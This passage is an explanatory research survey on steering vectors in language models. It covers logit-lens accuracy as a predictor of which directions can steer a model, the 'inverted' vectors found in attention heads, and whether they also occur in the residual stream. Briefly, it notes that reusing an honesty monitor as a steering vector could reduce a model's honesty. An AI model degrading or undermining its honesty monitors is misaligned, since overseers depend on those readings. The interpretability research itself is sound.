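The logit lens might better predict which directions can steer a model. It applies the model's final output matrix to activations at an earlier layer, which gives an early prediction of the next word. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes choosing concepts and layers by how accurate these early predictions are. Continents had a peak accuracy of 0.68 and were easy to steer, while whether a number is odd or even had a peak accuracy of 0.02 and was not. However, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found tasks that steering could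 induce even though the logit lens could not read them, so a low accuracy is not a reason to rule a direction out.

Detection accuracy is still useful for shortlisting directions. The experimenter can then steer with each candidate at a few small doses of both signs, discard candidates that have no more effect than random vectors, and use the slope of the dose-response curve to choose the sign. The experimenter should confirm the result on a separate set of inputs. A direction that suppresses its concept when added can still serve as a monitor, because its readings remain accurate. However, reusing a good honesty monitor as a steering vector could make the model less honest.

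### From attention heads to the residual stream

Torop and colleagues looked for inverted vectors only in attention heads, while most steering experiments use the residual stream. Inverted vectors may be less common there because the stream contains the sum of all the heads' outputs, so its difference of means combines the heads that promote a concept with those that suppress it. In the example with three heads, the suppressing head lowers the total to +1.8 but doesn't make it negative.

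For small doses, if the output depends linearly on the activation, adding the difference of means changes the output by the average difference in output between texts with the concept and texts without it. If texts with the concept make the model express it more, adding the difference of means must do so too.

Real experiments often break these conditions. Many build the vector from the end of an answer but add it to the tokens of a question, where later layers may process it differently. At middle layers, the output also depends on activations at other tokens, which the vector leaves out. Large doses are outside the range where a linear approximation works well.

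Hong's result is a possible case of inversion in the residual stream, but it doesn't meet the definition. He tested only one strength, so a rank correlation between dose and response can't be calculated, and the effects were very small. Sadeghi and Becker found that good detectors of truthfulness steered more weakly, but they found no reversal at the layers in their main comparison. They tested few concepts and did not look for inverted vectors. A direct test would apply the three conditions to residual-stream vectors at every layer, for the same models and concepts in which Torop and colleagues found inverted heads.
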